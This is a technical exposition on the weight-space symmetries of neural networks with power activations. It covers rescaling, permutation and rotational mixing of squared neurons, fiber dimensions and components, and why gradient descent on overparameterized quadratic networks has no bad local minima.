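# Weight-space symmetries of networks with squared and polynomial activations

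## When different weights compute the same function

A neural network computes an output from an input using many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Many different settings of the weights can produce exactly the same function. How many depends largely on the activation, the fixed function that each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. When the activation is a square or another power, algebra can determine much about which settings are equivalent. The changes that preserve the function range from reordering the neurons to continuous rotations that mix them.

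The simplest case has one hidden layer. The network takes n inputs, passes them through h hidden neurons and produces m outputs:

f(x) = a_1 σ(w_1·x) + a_2 σ(w_2·x) + … + a_h σ(w_h·x)

Neuron i multiplies the inputs by its input weights w_i, adds up the products and applies the activation σ. The network multiplies the result by the neuron's readout weights a_i, one number per output, and sums over all neurons. If the w_i are the rows of a matrix W and the a_i are the columns of a matrix A, the network computes f(x) = Aσ(Wx), where σ acts on each coordinate separately. A power activation, or monomial, is σ(t) = t^k, where the degree k is a whole number of at least 2. For now, the formula leaves out biases, the constants that many networks add before the activation.

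### A network with two neurons

Take three inputs, two squared neurons and two outputs, the shape that Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, use as their running example. One network of this shape is

f(x) = (4, 8)(x_1 + 2x_2)^2 + (1, −1)(x_2 − x_3)^2

The first neuron has input weights (1, 2, 0) and readout weights (4, 8). Doubling the input weights to (2, 4, 0) quadruples the neuron's activation on every input, and dividing the readout weights by four, to (1, 2), restores both outputs. The same works for any non-zero factor c, with c^2 as the divisor. When c is −1, the readout weights stay the same because squaring removes the sign. Listing the two neurons in the opposite order also leaves the outputs unchanged.

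Each of these changes is a weight-space symmetry, meaning that it alters the weights but leaves the function the same on every input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) distinguishes these strict symmetries from looser ones, such as changes that preserve only the training loss or only the outputs on a particular batch of data. The fiber of a function is the set of all weights that compute it.

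Usevich and colleagues note that a network of this shape has no equivalents beyond reordering and rescaling if A is invertible and the rows of W are linearly independent. Both conditions hold in our example, so its fiber contains only reorderings and rescalings of the original weights. The weight space has ten dimensions, six for W and four for A. The fiber consists of eight separate two-dimensional sheets in this space, one for each choice of ordering and of the two signs. The sizes of the two scale factors are the coordinates on each sheet.

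The trivial symmetries are reordering the neurons and rescaling each neuron's input weights while changing its readout weights to compensate. Together they replace W by PDW and A by AD^(−k)P^T, where P is a permutation matrix and D is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on the diagonal. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2024) attributes reordering to the wiring, since hidden neurons have no inherent order, and rescaling to the activation. Rescaling is possible whenever σ(ct) = bσ(t) for some numbers c and b; for a power activation of degree k, b = c^k. Because c varies continuously, the fibers of power-activation networks (the sets of weights that compute the same function) are generally infinite, as *Learning on a Razor's Edge* (2025) notes in passing.

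### Moving a matrix through the activation

Instead of collecting such tricks one at a time, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, compute them from the activation. Let z be the vector of h numbers about to enter the activation, and multiply it first by an invertible matrix M. For some choices of M, applying the activation first and multiplying by another invertible matrix N afterwards gives the same result:

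σ(Mz) = Nσ(z) for every z

The matrices M for which such an N exists form a group, called the intertwiner group of the activation, because their products and inverses also qualify. Substituting the unit vectors, which have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, gives N. A power activation leaves them unchanged, so column j of N is column j of M with each entry raised to the k-th power.

An element of the group acts on two successive weight matrices at once. Replace W by MW and A by AN^(−1). Then

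AN^(−1)σ(MWx) = AN^(−1)Nσ(Wx) = Aσ(Wx)

and the function is what it was. In the two-neuron example, doubling the first neuron's input weights corresponds to M with diagonal (2, 1) and N with diagonal (4, 1). In a deeper network each hidden layer gets its own pair, and the matrix W_2 between the first and second hidden layers becomes M_2W_2N_1^(−1). The factor on the right undoes the change made in the first layer, and the factor on the left starts a new one.

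For σ(t) = t^k with k at least 2, only the trivial symmetries pass this test, and the proof is short. Write m_ij and n_ij for the entries of M and N. Coordinate i of the defining equation is

(m_i1 z_1 + … + m_ih z_h)^k = n_i1 z_1^k + … + n_ih z_h^k

The right side contains only pure powers. Suppose row i of M had two non-zero entries, m_ij and m_il. Expanding the left side would then produce the cross term

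k m_ij^(k−1) m_il z_j^(k−1) z_l

Its coefficient is not zero, and no other term of the expansion has the same variables with the same exponents, so it cannot cancel. The right side has no such term, which is a contradiction because polynomials that agree for every z have equal coefficients. Row i therefore has at most one non-zero entry. Since M is invertible, each row has exactly one non-zero entry, and these entries lie in different columns, so M is a permutation matrix P times an invertible diagonal matrix D. Conversely, every M = PD qualifies, with N = PD^k.

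Godfrey and colleagues prove the exclusion of mixing for a much wider class, by differentiation. Taking the derivative of coordinate i with respect to z_j gives σ′(m_i1 z_1 + … + m_ih z_h) m_ij = n_ij σ′(z_j). The right side depends on z_j alone. If m_ij and some other entry of the row were both non-zero, the left side would vary with another coordinate too, unless σ′ were constant. So no matrix that mixes neurons belongs to the group of any activation that is non-constant, non-linear and differentiable except at finitely many points. Activations differ only in the rescalings they permit:

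| Activation | Matrices M in the group | Matrix N after the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, σ(t) = t | all invertible matrices | M |
| Sigmoid, σ(t) = e^t/(1 + e^t) | permutations | M |
| ReLU, σ(t) = max(0, t) | PD with positive diagonal entries | M |
| Power, σ(t) = t^k, k ≥ 2 | PD with non-zero diagonal entries | M with entries raised to the k-th power |

The identity row is the case k = 1, where the expansion has no cross terms. ReLU does not allow negative factors, because they would swap the half-line where it is zero with the half-line where it is not. The sigmoid allows no rescaling, and according to *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), neither do GELU and SiLU, which are smooth relatives of ReLU. Squared ReLU, max(0, t)^2, allows positive factors, and multiplying its input by such a factor c multiplies its output by c^2.

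ReLU symmetries cannot mix neurons, and this has visible effects in trained networks. Godfrey and colleagues took small image classifiers with ReLU activations, multiplied the weights of one layer by a random matrix, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. The networks lost significantly less accuracy when the matrix came from the ReLU group than when it was a random rotation. They also proved that the ReLU group consists of exactly the matrices that permute the hidden layer's positive coordinate half-axes, one per neuron. Based on this, they cautiously suggested that the group may justify the common habit of interpreting single neurons instead of arbitrary combinations of them.

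### What a particular next layer allows

That argument does not extend to powers. Their intertwiner group also preserves the coordinate axes, but this does not show that squared neurons are as individually meaningful as ReLU neurons, because the intertwiner condition is stricter than necessary to keep the function unchanged.

The intertwiner group consists of the changes M that work whatever the next layer is. Suppose that for every readout matrix A there is a matrix A′ with A′σ(Mz) = Aσ(z) for all z. Taking A to be the identity gives A′σ(Mz) = σ(z). The powers z_1^k, …, z_h^k are linearly independent, so A′ must be invertible, and M belongs to the intertwiner group with N = A′^(−1).

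A given network has one particular next layer, whose m outputs are weighted sums of the h activations. If m is smaller than h, these sums do not determine all the activations, so cross terms that a mixing matrix creates in one neuron can cancel against cross terms from another when the readout sums them. The intertwiner condition can also be stricter than necessary on the input side. It must hold for every z with h coordinates, but the network only produces vectors of the form Wx, which fill only part of that space when there are fewer inputs than hidden neurons.

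So the full set of function-preserving changes always includes the intertwiner changes and may include many more. With two or more squared neurons and a single output, it includes many more whatever the weights are, because the neurons can be rotated into one another.

With other activations, the extra freedom often exists only at special weights. If a neuron's readout weights are all zero, its input weights can be anything. If two neurons have the same input weights, only the sum of their readout weights matters. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of neuron inactive and the second redundant, and notes that a smaller network could compute the same function.

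ReLU has a less obvious case, which rests on the identity max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t. Two neurons with input weights w and −w and readouts 1 and −1 together output w·x. With a second such pair, whose input weights are v and −v, the four neurons compute (w + v)·x. Adding any vector u to w and subtracting it from v leaves this sum unchanged, provided the negated partners are adjusted to match. Reordering and rescaling the neurons cannot produce this change. GELU satisfies the same identity, and Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, found that GELU networks trained to reproduce small photographs learned many first-layer neurons in negated pairs.

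Randomly drawn weights avoid exact coincidences like these with probability one. A property holds for generic weights if it holds for all weights outside a set of measure zero. A network is identifiable if its function determines its weights up to the trivial symmetries, and finitely identifiable if, up to those symmetries, only finitely many choices of weights give the same function. Usevich and colleagues apply both terms to an architecture, meaning the layer widths and degrees, when the property holds for generic weights. They also give a counting test for power activations without biases. The architecture is finitely identifiable exactly when the dimension of the set of functions it can compute equals the number of weights minus one for each hidden neuron's scale factor. In the two-neuron example, the required dimension is 10 − 2 = 8.

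Computing an intertwiner group takes a few lines of algebra, but proving that a fiber contains only the weights related by that group is much harder. Shahverdi and colleagues list proofs for hyperbolic tangent activations and for power activations of sufficiently large degree, while only partial results exist for deep ReLU networks.

### What a claim about one neuron needs

Suppose an analyst inspects a trained network and reports that neuron 7 detects a certain pattern in the input. The network's weights are one point in a fiber, the set of all weights that compute the same function. The finding is about the function only if it holds at every point in the fiber.

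If the trivial symmetries are the only ones, the function a network computes determines each neuron's contribution to the output, such as a_7(w_7·x)^k for neuron 7, although the number 7 is arbitrary. It also determines the line along which the neuron's input weights point, but not their length or sign. If neurons can mix, even the individual contributions are no longer fixed, because the same total can be split into terms in more than one way.

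Ranking neurons by the size of their loss gradients partly reflects an arbitrary choice of scale. If we multiply a neuron's input weights by c and divide its readout weights by c^k, the network still computes the same function. By the chain rule, however, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input weights is divided by c, and the gradient with respect to the readout weights is multiplied by c^k.

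*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows a problem this can cause in transformers, the networks behind current language models. Their attention heads contain two matrices, query and key, that affect the output only through their product, so scaling the first by c and the second by 1/c leaves the output unchanged. Kim proved that, as long as the gradients are non-zero, such rescalings can put the heads in any order of gradient size. In the most extreme of 14 pruning tests, two equivalent versions of a sentiment classifier made identical predictions before pruning. Kim then removed 22 heads from each by gradient rank. Four of the 22 differed between the versions, and the pruned classifiers scored 50.92% and 94.84%.

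*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses a principle from Barbiero and colleagues that if an explanation changes between two internal descriptions that produce the same behaviour, the change reflects the interpreter's choice of description and not the model's structure. The paper objects that this leaves open how violating the principle causes an existing method to fail in practice. The pruned classifiers are at least one example of such a failure, although the method that failed was for compression, not explanation.

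Networks that compute the same function can differ in their hidden activity as well as their weights. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, compared networks by how similarly their hidden layers respond to each pair of inputs, a common method in neuroscience and machine learning. Networks with more neurons than they needed could compute the same function with nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity. Theiss and colleagues also found that, under certain conditions, selecting the smallest-norm weights in the fiber removes this ambiguity. A claim about hidden neurons can then be well defined even when the function alone does not determine it, provided that training selects those weights.

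## Squared activations with one output: the neurons can be rotated

The two-neuron example of the previous section has no equivalents beyond reordering and rescaling. Deleting its second output changes that. What remains is

f(x) = 4(x_1 + 2x_2)^2 + (x_2 − x_3)^2

and infinitely many other pairs of neurons, with quite different input weights, compute the same function. Every network with one output and at least two squared neurons has this kind of freedom. A single symmetric matrix explains why.

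### One matrix contains the whole function

With one output, the readout of neuron i is a single number a_i. The square it multiplies is a quadratic form:

(w_i·x)^2 = (x^T w_i)(w_i^T x) = x^T (w_i w_i^T) x

Here w_i w_i^T is the n × n matrix whose entries are the products of pairs of entries of w_i. Adding the neurons gives

f(x) = x^T S x, with S = a_1 w_1 w_1^T + … + a_h w_h w_h^T = W^T diag(a) W

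where diag(a) has the readouts on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For the network above,

| S | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| x_2 | 8 | 17 | −1 |
| x_3 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The function also determines S. If e_j is the input with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, then f(e_j) is the diagonal entry S_jj, and f(e_j + e_l) equals S_jj + S_ll + 2S_jl, which gives the off-diagonal entry S_jl. These n(n+1)/2 inputs are enough to recover the whole matrix. Two networks therefore compute the same function exactly when they have the same S, so the fiber of f is the set of all pairs (a, W) with W^T diag(a) W = S.

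The rank of S, its number of linearly independent rows, is at most h, because S is a sum of h matrices of rank one. Conversely, any symmetric matrix of rank h or less comes from some network with h neurons, such as one that uses the matrix's eigenvectors as input weights and its eigenvalues as readouts. A later section considers the eigenvectors of S as candidate features. *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the functions of a width-h network as the symmetric matrices of rank at most h. When h is at least n, this set contains every symmetric n × n matrix.

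### Which mixtures of neurons leave S alone

Rescaling can turn every non-zero readout into 1 or −1. Multiplying w_i by the square root of |a_i| and dividing a_i by |a_i| leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged. In the example, the first neuron's weight vector becomes (2, 4, 0) with readout 1, and the second neuron already has readout 1.

Suppose that no readout is zero, and list the p neurons with readout 1 before the q neurons with readout −1, so that p + q = h. Write J for the diagonal matrix of these signs. Then S = W^T J W. Now replace W by MW, where M is an h × h matrix, so that each new neuron's input weights are a mixture of the old ones. The new matrix is

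(MW)^T J (MW) = W^T (M^T J M) W

and it equals S whenever M^T J M = J. The matrices with this property form the group O(p,q). They preserve the sum of p squares minus q squares. If all the signs agree, the condition reduces to M^T M = I, and M belongs to O(h), the group of rotations and reflections in h dimensions.

In the same-sign case, if every readout is 1, then f(x) is the squared length of the vector Wx, which does not change when Wx is rotated. The rotation changes the individual activations but not their sum, which is the output. No matrix placed after the activation could restore the individual activations, so the rotation is not in the intertwiner group.

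Does every change of the form MW that preserves S come from O(p,q)? It does if W has full row rank, meaning that its h rows are linearly independent. This requires h ≤ n. Such a W has a right inverse R = W^T(WW^T)^(−1), with WR = I. If MW and W give the same S, then

W^T M^T J M W = W^T J W

Multiplying by R^T on the left and R on the right cancels the outer matrices and leaves M^T J M = J.

Arjevani and colleagues show that when the rows of W are independent, every equivalent network with the same signs has weights of the form MW. In this case S has rank h. Any other W′ with the same signs and the same S must also have independent rows, since otherwise S would have lower rank. The rows of W and the rows of W′ are then both bases of the column space of S, so W′ = MW for some invertible M. The previous argument puts M in O(p,q), and M is unique because the rows of W are independent.

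When h equals the rank of S, the network has exactly as many positive readouts as S has positive eigenvalues, and as many negative readouts as S has negative eigenvalues. To see why, consider the inputs for which every neuron with a positive readout outputs zero. They form a space of dimension at least n minus the number of positive readouts, and f is never positive there. If S had more positive eigenvalues than the network has positive readouts, this space would share a non-zero vector with the span of the corresponding eigenvectors, where f is positive at every non-zero vector. This is a contradiction, so a network of any width needs at least as many positive readouts as S has positive eigenvalues. The same argument applies to the negative ones. When h equals the rank of S, there are only as many readouts as non-zero eigenvalues, so both numbers must match.

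When h equals the rank, every network in the fiber comes from any other by rescaling the neurons, reordering them and applying a matrix in O(p,q).

### A rotation and a hyperbolic rotation

Start with f(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2, where each neuron reads one input. Let M have rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), a rotation by about 53 degrees. The new network computes

(0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2)^2 + (−0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2)^2

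The first square expands to 0.36x_1^2 + 0.96x_1x_2 + 0.64x_2^2 and the second to 0.64x_1^2 − 0.96x_1x_2 + 0.36x_2^2. The cross terms cancel and the sum is x_1^2 + x_2^2 again. On the input (1, 0), the original neurons contribute 1 and 0, while the rotated ones contribute 0.36 and 0.64. We can point the first neuron in any direction in the plane by choosing another angle.

Applying the same M to the three-input example gives neurons with input weights (1.2, 3.2, −0.8) and (−1.6, −2.6, −0.6), both with readout 1. Their squares add up to the same S. The second neuron did not use x_1 in the original network, but now both neurons use all three inputs.

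With opposite signs, ordinary rotations no longer work. For f(x) = x_1^2 − x_2^2, take M with rows (1.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 1.25):

(1.25x_1 + 0.75x_2)^2 − (0.75x_1 + 1.25x_2)^2

The coefficient of x_1^2 is 1.5625 − 0.5625 = 1, the coefficient of x_2^2 is 0.5625 − 1.5625 = −1, and the two cross terms, each 1.875x_1x_2, cancel. This change of weights is a hyperbolic rotation, which in general has rows (cosh t, sinh t) and (sinh t, cosh t). It leaves the function the same because cosh^2 t − sinh^2 t = 1. The function factors as (x_1 + x_2)(x_1 − x_2), and the change doubles the first factor and halves the second.

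Unlike ordinary rotations, hyperbolic rotations can make the input weights arbitrarily large. If the first factor grows a hundredfold instead of twofold, the input weights become (50.005, 49.995) and (49.995, 50.005), which point in directions about a hundredth of a degree apart. On the input (1, 0), the two neurons contribute roughly 2,500.5 and −2,499.5, and the output is still 1. Deleting the first neuron to test its importance would change the output on this input by about 2,500.5, compared with 1 in the original network. If all the readouts have the same sign, the weights can't grow like this, because once the readouts are normalised to 1 or −1, rotations keep the total squared length of the input weights constant.

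The mixed case restricts single neurons slightly. In every two-neuron network for x_1^2 − x_2^2 with readouts 1 and −1, the input weights (c, d) of the positive neuron satisfy c^2 − d^2 = 1. Its weight on x_1 is therefore always larger in magnitude than its weight on x_2, although the ratio of the magnitudes can be arbitrarily close to one.

Fixing the readouts during training, as some theoretical studies do, removes the rescaling but not the mixing. Take 4x_1^2 + x_2^2 and keep the readouts at 4 and 1. The network

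4(0.6x_1 + 0.4x_2)^2 + (−1.6x_1 + 0.6x_2)^2

computes the same function. It uses the same rotation as before, adjusted for the unequal readouts. In general, if D is the diagonal matrix with entries √|a_i|, the matrix D^(−1)MD does for the original readouts what M does for readouts of 1 and −1.

### Counting the free dimensions

An h × h matrix M has h^2 entries. The equation M^T J M = J equates two symmetric matrices, which amounts to h(h+1)/2 separate conditions. The difference, h(h−1)/2, is the dimension of O(p,q), whatever p and q are. For h = 2 it is 1, the angle of the rotation or the parameter t of the hyperbolic rotation. Rescaling adds one dimension per neuron, so when the rows of W are independent and no readout is zero, the fiber has dimension

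h(h−1)/2 + h = h(h+1)/2

Counting dimensions independently gives the same number. The symmetric n × n matrices of rank exactly h form a smooth space of dimension h(2n−h+1)/2, and the network has hn input weights and h readouts. Subtracting the dimension of the functions from the number of weights gives h(n+1) − h(2n−h+1)/2 = h(h+1)/2.

In the example with n = 3 and h = 2, the network has 8 weights. A symmetric 3 × 3 matrix has 6 free entries, and requiring rank 2 makes its determinant zero, which removes one degree of freedom. The set of functions is therefore 5-dimensional, and the fiber has 8 − 5 = 3 dimensions, one from rotation and two from rescaling.

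| Inputs n | Neurons h | Weights | Dimension of the functions | Fiber: rescaling | Fiber: mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 55 | 40 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,050 | 3,775 | 50 | 1,225 |

The number of symmetry dimensions from rescaling alone grows linearly with the number of neurons, while the number from mixing grows quadratically. In the last row, about a quarter of the network's weight dimensions have no effect on the function, almost entirely because of mixing.

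The counting test of Usevich and colleagues gives the same result. In the example, it requires the set of functions to have dimension 8 − 2 = 6, but the true dimension is 5. For h ≤ n the shortfall is always h(h−1)/2, so only a network with a single neuron passes. Usevich and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for identifiability. For one output and h ≤ n, it requires a degree of at least (2h−1)/(h−1) = 2 + 1/(h−1), which is always more than 2, so squared activations never meet it. Failing a sufficient condition doesn't by itself rule out identifiability, but here the rotations show that the network is not identifiable.

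### More neurons than the function needs

The proof that M must lie in O(p,q) used the independence of the rows of W. If h exceeds n, the rows cannot be independent. They can also be dependent in a narrower network, for example when two neurons have proportional input weights. In either case, the vectors Wx don't fill the hidden space. The quadratic forms given by M^T J M and J only have to agree on those vectors, so some matrices outside O(p,q) also leave the output unchanged.

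The smallest example has one input and two neurons. Readouts (1, 1) with input weights cos t and sin t give the function x^2 for any t. So do readouts (1, −1) with input weights cosh t and sinh t. The two families meet at t = 0, where the second neuron has input weight zero, so its readout can move from 1 to −1 without changing the function. When a network has more neurons than it needs, the function therefore does not determine the number of negative readouts. More generally, Usevich and colleagues prove that in networks with power activations and no biases, adding one neuron to any hidden layer always produces infinitely many non-equivalent ways to write the same function.

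The dimension formula changes too, but in the other direction, because some elements of O(p,q) now have no effect on W. With one input and three neurons, W is a single vector in three-dimensional space, and rotations about that vector don't change it. Three rescalings and three dimensions of rotation would give six dimensions, but one dimension of rotation has no effect, so the fiber of a non-zero function has dimension five at generic weights. This matches the six dimensions of weight space minus the one dimension of the set of functions cx^2. In general, for h ≥ n, the fiber's dimension is h(n+1) − n(n+1)/2.

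### How many pieces the fiber has

A fiber can consist of separate pieces, called connected components. Any continuous change of the weights that leads from one component to another alters the function along the way. Arjevani and colleagues determine the number of components from the rank of S and the signs of its eigenvalues.

| Function | Connected components of the fiber |
|---|---|
| Rank of S greater than h | none, the fiber is empty |
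| Rank h, all non-zero eigenvalues of one sign | 2 |
| Rank h, both signs, s_+ of them positive | 4 × (number of ways to choose s_+ of the h neurons) |
| Rank less than h | 1 |

When S has rank h, a readout that passed through zero would lower that rank, so each neuron keeps its sign along any continuous path in the fiber. If both signs are present, each choice of which neurons are positive gives a separate part of the fiber, and the pieces of each part correspond to those of O(p,q). This group has four pieces, which correspond to the signs of the determinants of two blocks of M, the p × p block for the positive neurons and the q × q block for the negative ones. If all the neurons have the same sign, the group is O(h), which has two pieces, the rotations (determinant 1) and the transformations that include a reflection (determinant −1).

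When h = 2, the fiber of x_1^2 + x_2^2 therefore has two pieces, and the fiber of x_1^2 − x_2^2 has 4 × 2 = 8. In the second case, the positive neuron satisfies c^2 = 1 + d^2 after normalisation, so its weight on x_1 is never zero and cannot change sign within a piece. The same holds for the negative neuron's weight on x_2. This gives four sign combinations for each of the two ways to assign the readouts. With ten neurons, the fiber has 2 pieces if all eigenvalues are positive and 4 × 252 = 1,008 if five are positive and five negative. Arjevani and colleagues suggest using the number of pieces as a local measure of how complex the loss landscape is.

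The number of pieces matters less for interpretation than it may seem, because reordering neurons and flipping the signs of their input weights can take any piece to any other. Up to these trivial symmetries, there is only one piece, and all the continuous mixing happens within it.

If the rank of S is below h, the weight settings that compute the same function form a connected set. Suppose one neuron has readout 1 and input weights w, and another has input weights zero. We can set the second neuron's readout to 1 without changing the output, then give the two neurons input weights (cos t)w and (sin t)w. As t goes from 0 to 90 degrees, the contribution moves from the first neuron to the second. At 180 degrees, it is back in the first neuron, whose input weights are now −w. A spare neuron therefore lets the others trade places, flip the signs of their input weights and exchange their readouts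 continuously.

If a network of this kind has no neuron with zero weights, we can always create one. When all readouts are 1 and some combination v_1w_1 + … + v_hw_h is zero, we scale v to length 1 and rotate continuously until v or −v is the first row of M. The first neuron's new input weights are then zero. With mixed signs, a hyperbolic rotation usually works too. The exception is a combination whose squared coefficients have the same sum over the positive neurons as over the negative ones. The simplest example is two neurons with the same input weights and opposite readouts, which cancel each other and can shrink to zero together. Arjevani and colleagues give a similar path for all such cases. Since the rank of S is at most n, every function has a connected fiber whenever h exceeds n.

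### What all equivalent networks share

The following are the same for every set of weights in a fiber:

- the matrix S, and so anything computed from it, such as its eigenvalues or its trace, which equals the sum of a_i|w_i|^2 over all neurons;
- the rank of S, which is the smallest number of neurons that can compute the function;
- the numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues of S, which are also the numbers of positive and negative readouts if h equals the rank;
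- the space spanned by the input weights of all neurons together, if h equals the rank.

The list does not include individual input weights w_i or individual contributions a_i(w_i·x)^2. It also leaves out the span of the positive neurons alone, because a hyperbolic rotation mixes positive neurons with negative ones. In the three-input example, S has rank 2 and two positive eigenvalues, about 20.85 and 1.15. The input weights of both neurons lie in the plane perpendicular to (2, −1, −1), as do those of every equivalent two-neuron network. An analyst could therefore safely report that changing the input along (2, −1, −1) affects no hidden neuron. A report that the second neuron does not depend on x_1 would be true of the original weights but not of the rotated ones.

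The condition on the span is necessary. If a network computes x_1^2, we can add two neurons with the same input weights w and readouts 1 and −1. Their contributions cancel on every input, whatever direction w points in.

Properties of the loss near a trained network can also depend on which weights represent the function. In *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, Dong and Cheng (2026) trained a network of squared neurons to almost zero error, then constructed equivalent networks by reordering and rescaling the neurons. They compared the networks by the second derivatives of the loss, a common measure of how flat a minimum is. Rescaling visibly changed the smallest curvatures with respect to the weights, but the curvatures with respect to the entries of S were numerically identical. Their general theory counts only reordering and rescaling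 as symmetries, and it applies only at weights where rescaling accounts for every infinitesimal change that preserves the function. No such weights exist for a network with two or more squared neurons and one output. The experiment is still informative because S identifies the function regardless of what other symmetries the network has.

More data do not help to find the individual neurons either. Several groups have studied this with a teacher network that has random weights and labels the data, and a student that infers the weights by optimal Bayesian reasoning. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) describes a point at which a student with squared activations, normally distributed weights and noise-free labels learns S perfectly, and so predicts every new label correctly, without having learned W and the readouts.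 *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) explains that a matrix of independent normal weights is exactly as probable after a rotation as before it, so nothing favours the teacher's weights over a rotated version.

Prior knowledge about the weights could distinguish the teacher's neurons from rotated versions. A prior that allows only input weights of 1 or −1 rules out most rotated versions, because their entries have other values. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) predicts that with enough data a student can align with the teacher's neurons when the weights are binary and the activation is generic. For normally distributed weights, the paper predicts this only when the activation has terms beyond the quadratic.

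## Training the one-output square network as a low-rank matrix factorization

A one-output square network's function determines the matrix S but not the neurons, although gradient descent adjusts the neurons and ends with particular ones. If every readout is fixed at 1, then S = W^T W and the output f(x) = x^T S x = |Wx|^2 is never negative. This makes S positive semidefinite, which for a symmetric matrix is the same as having no negative eigenvalues. Conversely, every positive semidefinite matrix of rank at most h can be written as W^T W with h neurons, so training amounts to a search for such a matrix.

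Training adjusts the factor W instead of S itself. Burer and Monteiro proposed this substitution in the early 2000s for semidefinite programs, optimization problems whose unknown is a positive semidefinite matrix, and it is now named after them. Any W gives a valid S of low rank, so there is no need to enforce constraints. However, the loss is no longer convex. For example, W and −W may both fit the data perfectly, while their average, the zero matrix, does not.

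### Each training example measures S

The output on an input x is the sum of x_j x_l S_jl over all pairs j, l. This is linear in the entries of S, with the entries of xx^T as coefficients. For example, the input (1, 2) with label 9 gives the equation S_11 + 4S_12 + 4S_22 = 9. *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations* (2017) uses this linearity to treat the network as a case of matrix sensing, the recovery of a matrix from linear measurements.

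Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik (2019), in *Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function*, determined how many training examples guarantee that a network that fits them also generalizes. Their labels come from a teacher network of the same form, whose weight matrix W* has rank n, where n is the input dimension. If the matrices xx^T of the training inputs span all symmetric n × n matrices, every network that fits the labels perfectly computes the teacher's function everywhere, even if it has more neurons than the teacher. Otherwise, some network fits every label but errs on new inputs. For inputs from a continuous distribution, n(n+1)/2 examples (5,050 when n = 100) suffice with probability one, and fewer never do.

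With the teacher x_1^2 + x_2^2 and only two training inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both labels are 1. A matrix S with ones on the diagonal and c off the diagonal is positive semidefinite and fits both labels for any c between −1 and 1. On the input (1, 1), the predictions of these networks range from 0 to 4, while the correct output is 2.

When the teacher has few neurons, its matrix has low rank and therefore fewer unknowns. A symmetric 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 has 490 degrees of freedom instead of 5,050. Soltani and Hegde (2018), in *Towards Provable Learning of Polynomial Neural Networks Using Low-Rank Matrix Estimation*, gave two algorithms for networks with far fewer neurons than inputs. They proved that the error shrinks by a constant factor per iteration and that the number of examples needed is nearly optimal. Both algorithms must be given the number of hidden neurons. *Algorithmic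 Regularization* covers the case where this number is unknown. The student has n neurons, more than the teacher, and can still generalize when the inputs are standard normal.

### Why spare neurons remove bad local minima

Gradient descent may fail to solve the equations even when there are enough of them. Let ℓ(S) be the training loss as a function of S. Predictions are linear in S, so ℓ is convex in S whenever the loss is convex in the prediction, as the squared and logistic losses are. Let G be the symmetric matrix of derivatives of ℓ with respect to the entries of S. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W is 2WG, so gradient descent can stop only where WG = 0.

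If W has rank n, this equation implies G = 0, so S minimizes ℓ over all symmetric matrices. Any stationary point that is not a global minimum must therefore have a W of rank less than n.

Suppose that h is at least n and that W has rank below n. Its h rows are then linearly dependent, so, as the previous section showed, a rotation can give one neuron zero input weights. Now give this spare neuron small weights tv. S changes by t^2 vv^T, and the loss changes by about t^2 v^T G v. If v^T G v is negative for some v, the loss falls, and the original weights were not a local minimum. If it is never negative, G is positive semidefinite, and for every positive semidefinite S′ convexity gives

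ℓ(S′) ≥ ℓ(S) + tr(G(S′ − S)) = ℓ(S) + tr(GS′) ≥ ℓ(S)

The middle step uses tr(GS) = 0, which follows from WG = 0. The last step holds because the product of two positive semidefinite matrices has a non-negative trace. So every local minimum is global, and every other critical point has a direction in which the loss curves downward.

*On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation* (Du and Lee, 2018) proves this for training with weight decay, for h ≥ n, any data set and any twice-differentiable convex loss. Gradient descent from a random start then reaches a global minimum, which is the lowest loss among the functions the network can represent. *Avoiding Spurious Local Minima in Deep Quadratic Networks* (Kazemipour, Larsen and Druckmann, 2020) points out that a network with only positive readouts can represent only positive semidefinite matrices, so if the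 labels are −x_1^2, the best such network outputs zero.

Du and Lee also treat networks with fewer neurons than inputs, provided that h(h+1)/2 exceeds the number of training examples N. They add a tiny random term tr(CW^T W) to the loss, where C is a random positive semidefinite matrix, and show that the altered loss has no bad local minima with probability one. The condition on h comes from counting dimensions. If the rows of W are linearly independent, WG = 0 requires G to have rank at most n − h. A symmetric matrix must satisfy h(h+1)/2 independent conditions to have rank that low, but G can vary through only N numbers, one per example, so a random C rules this case out. The rows must therefore be dependent, so the spare-neuron argument applies. For example, 45 neurons are enough for 1,000 examples, regardless of the number of inputs.

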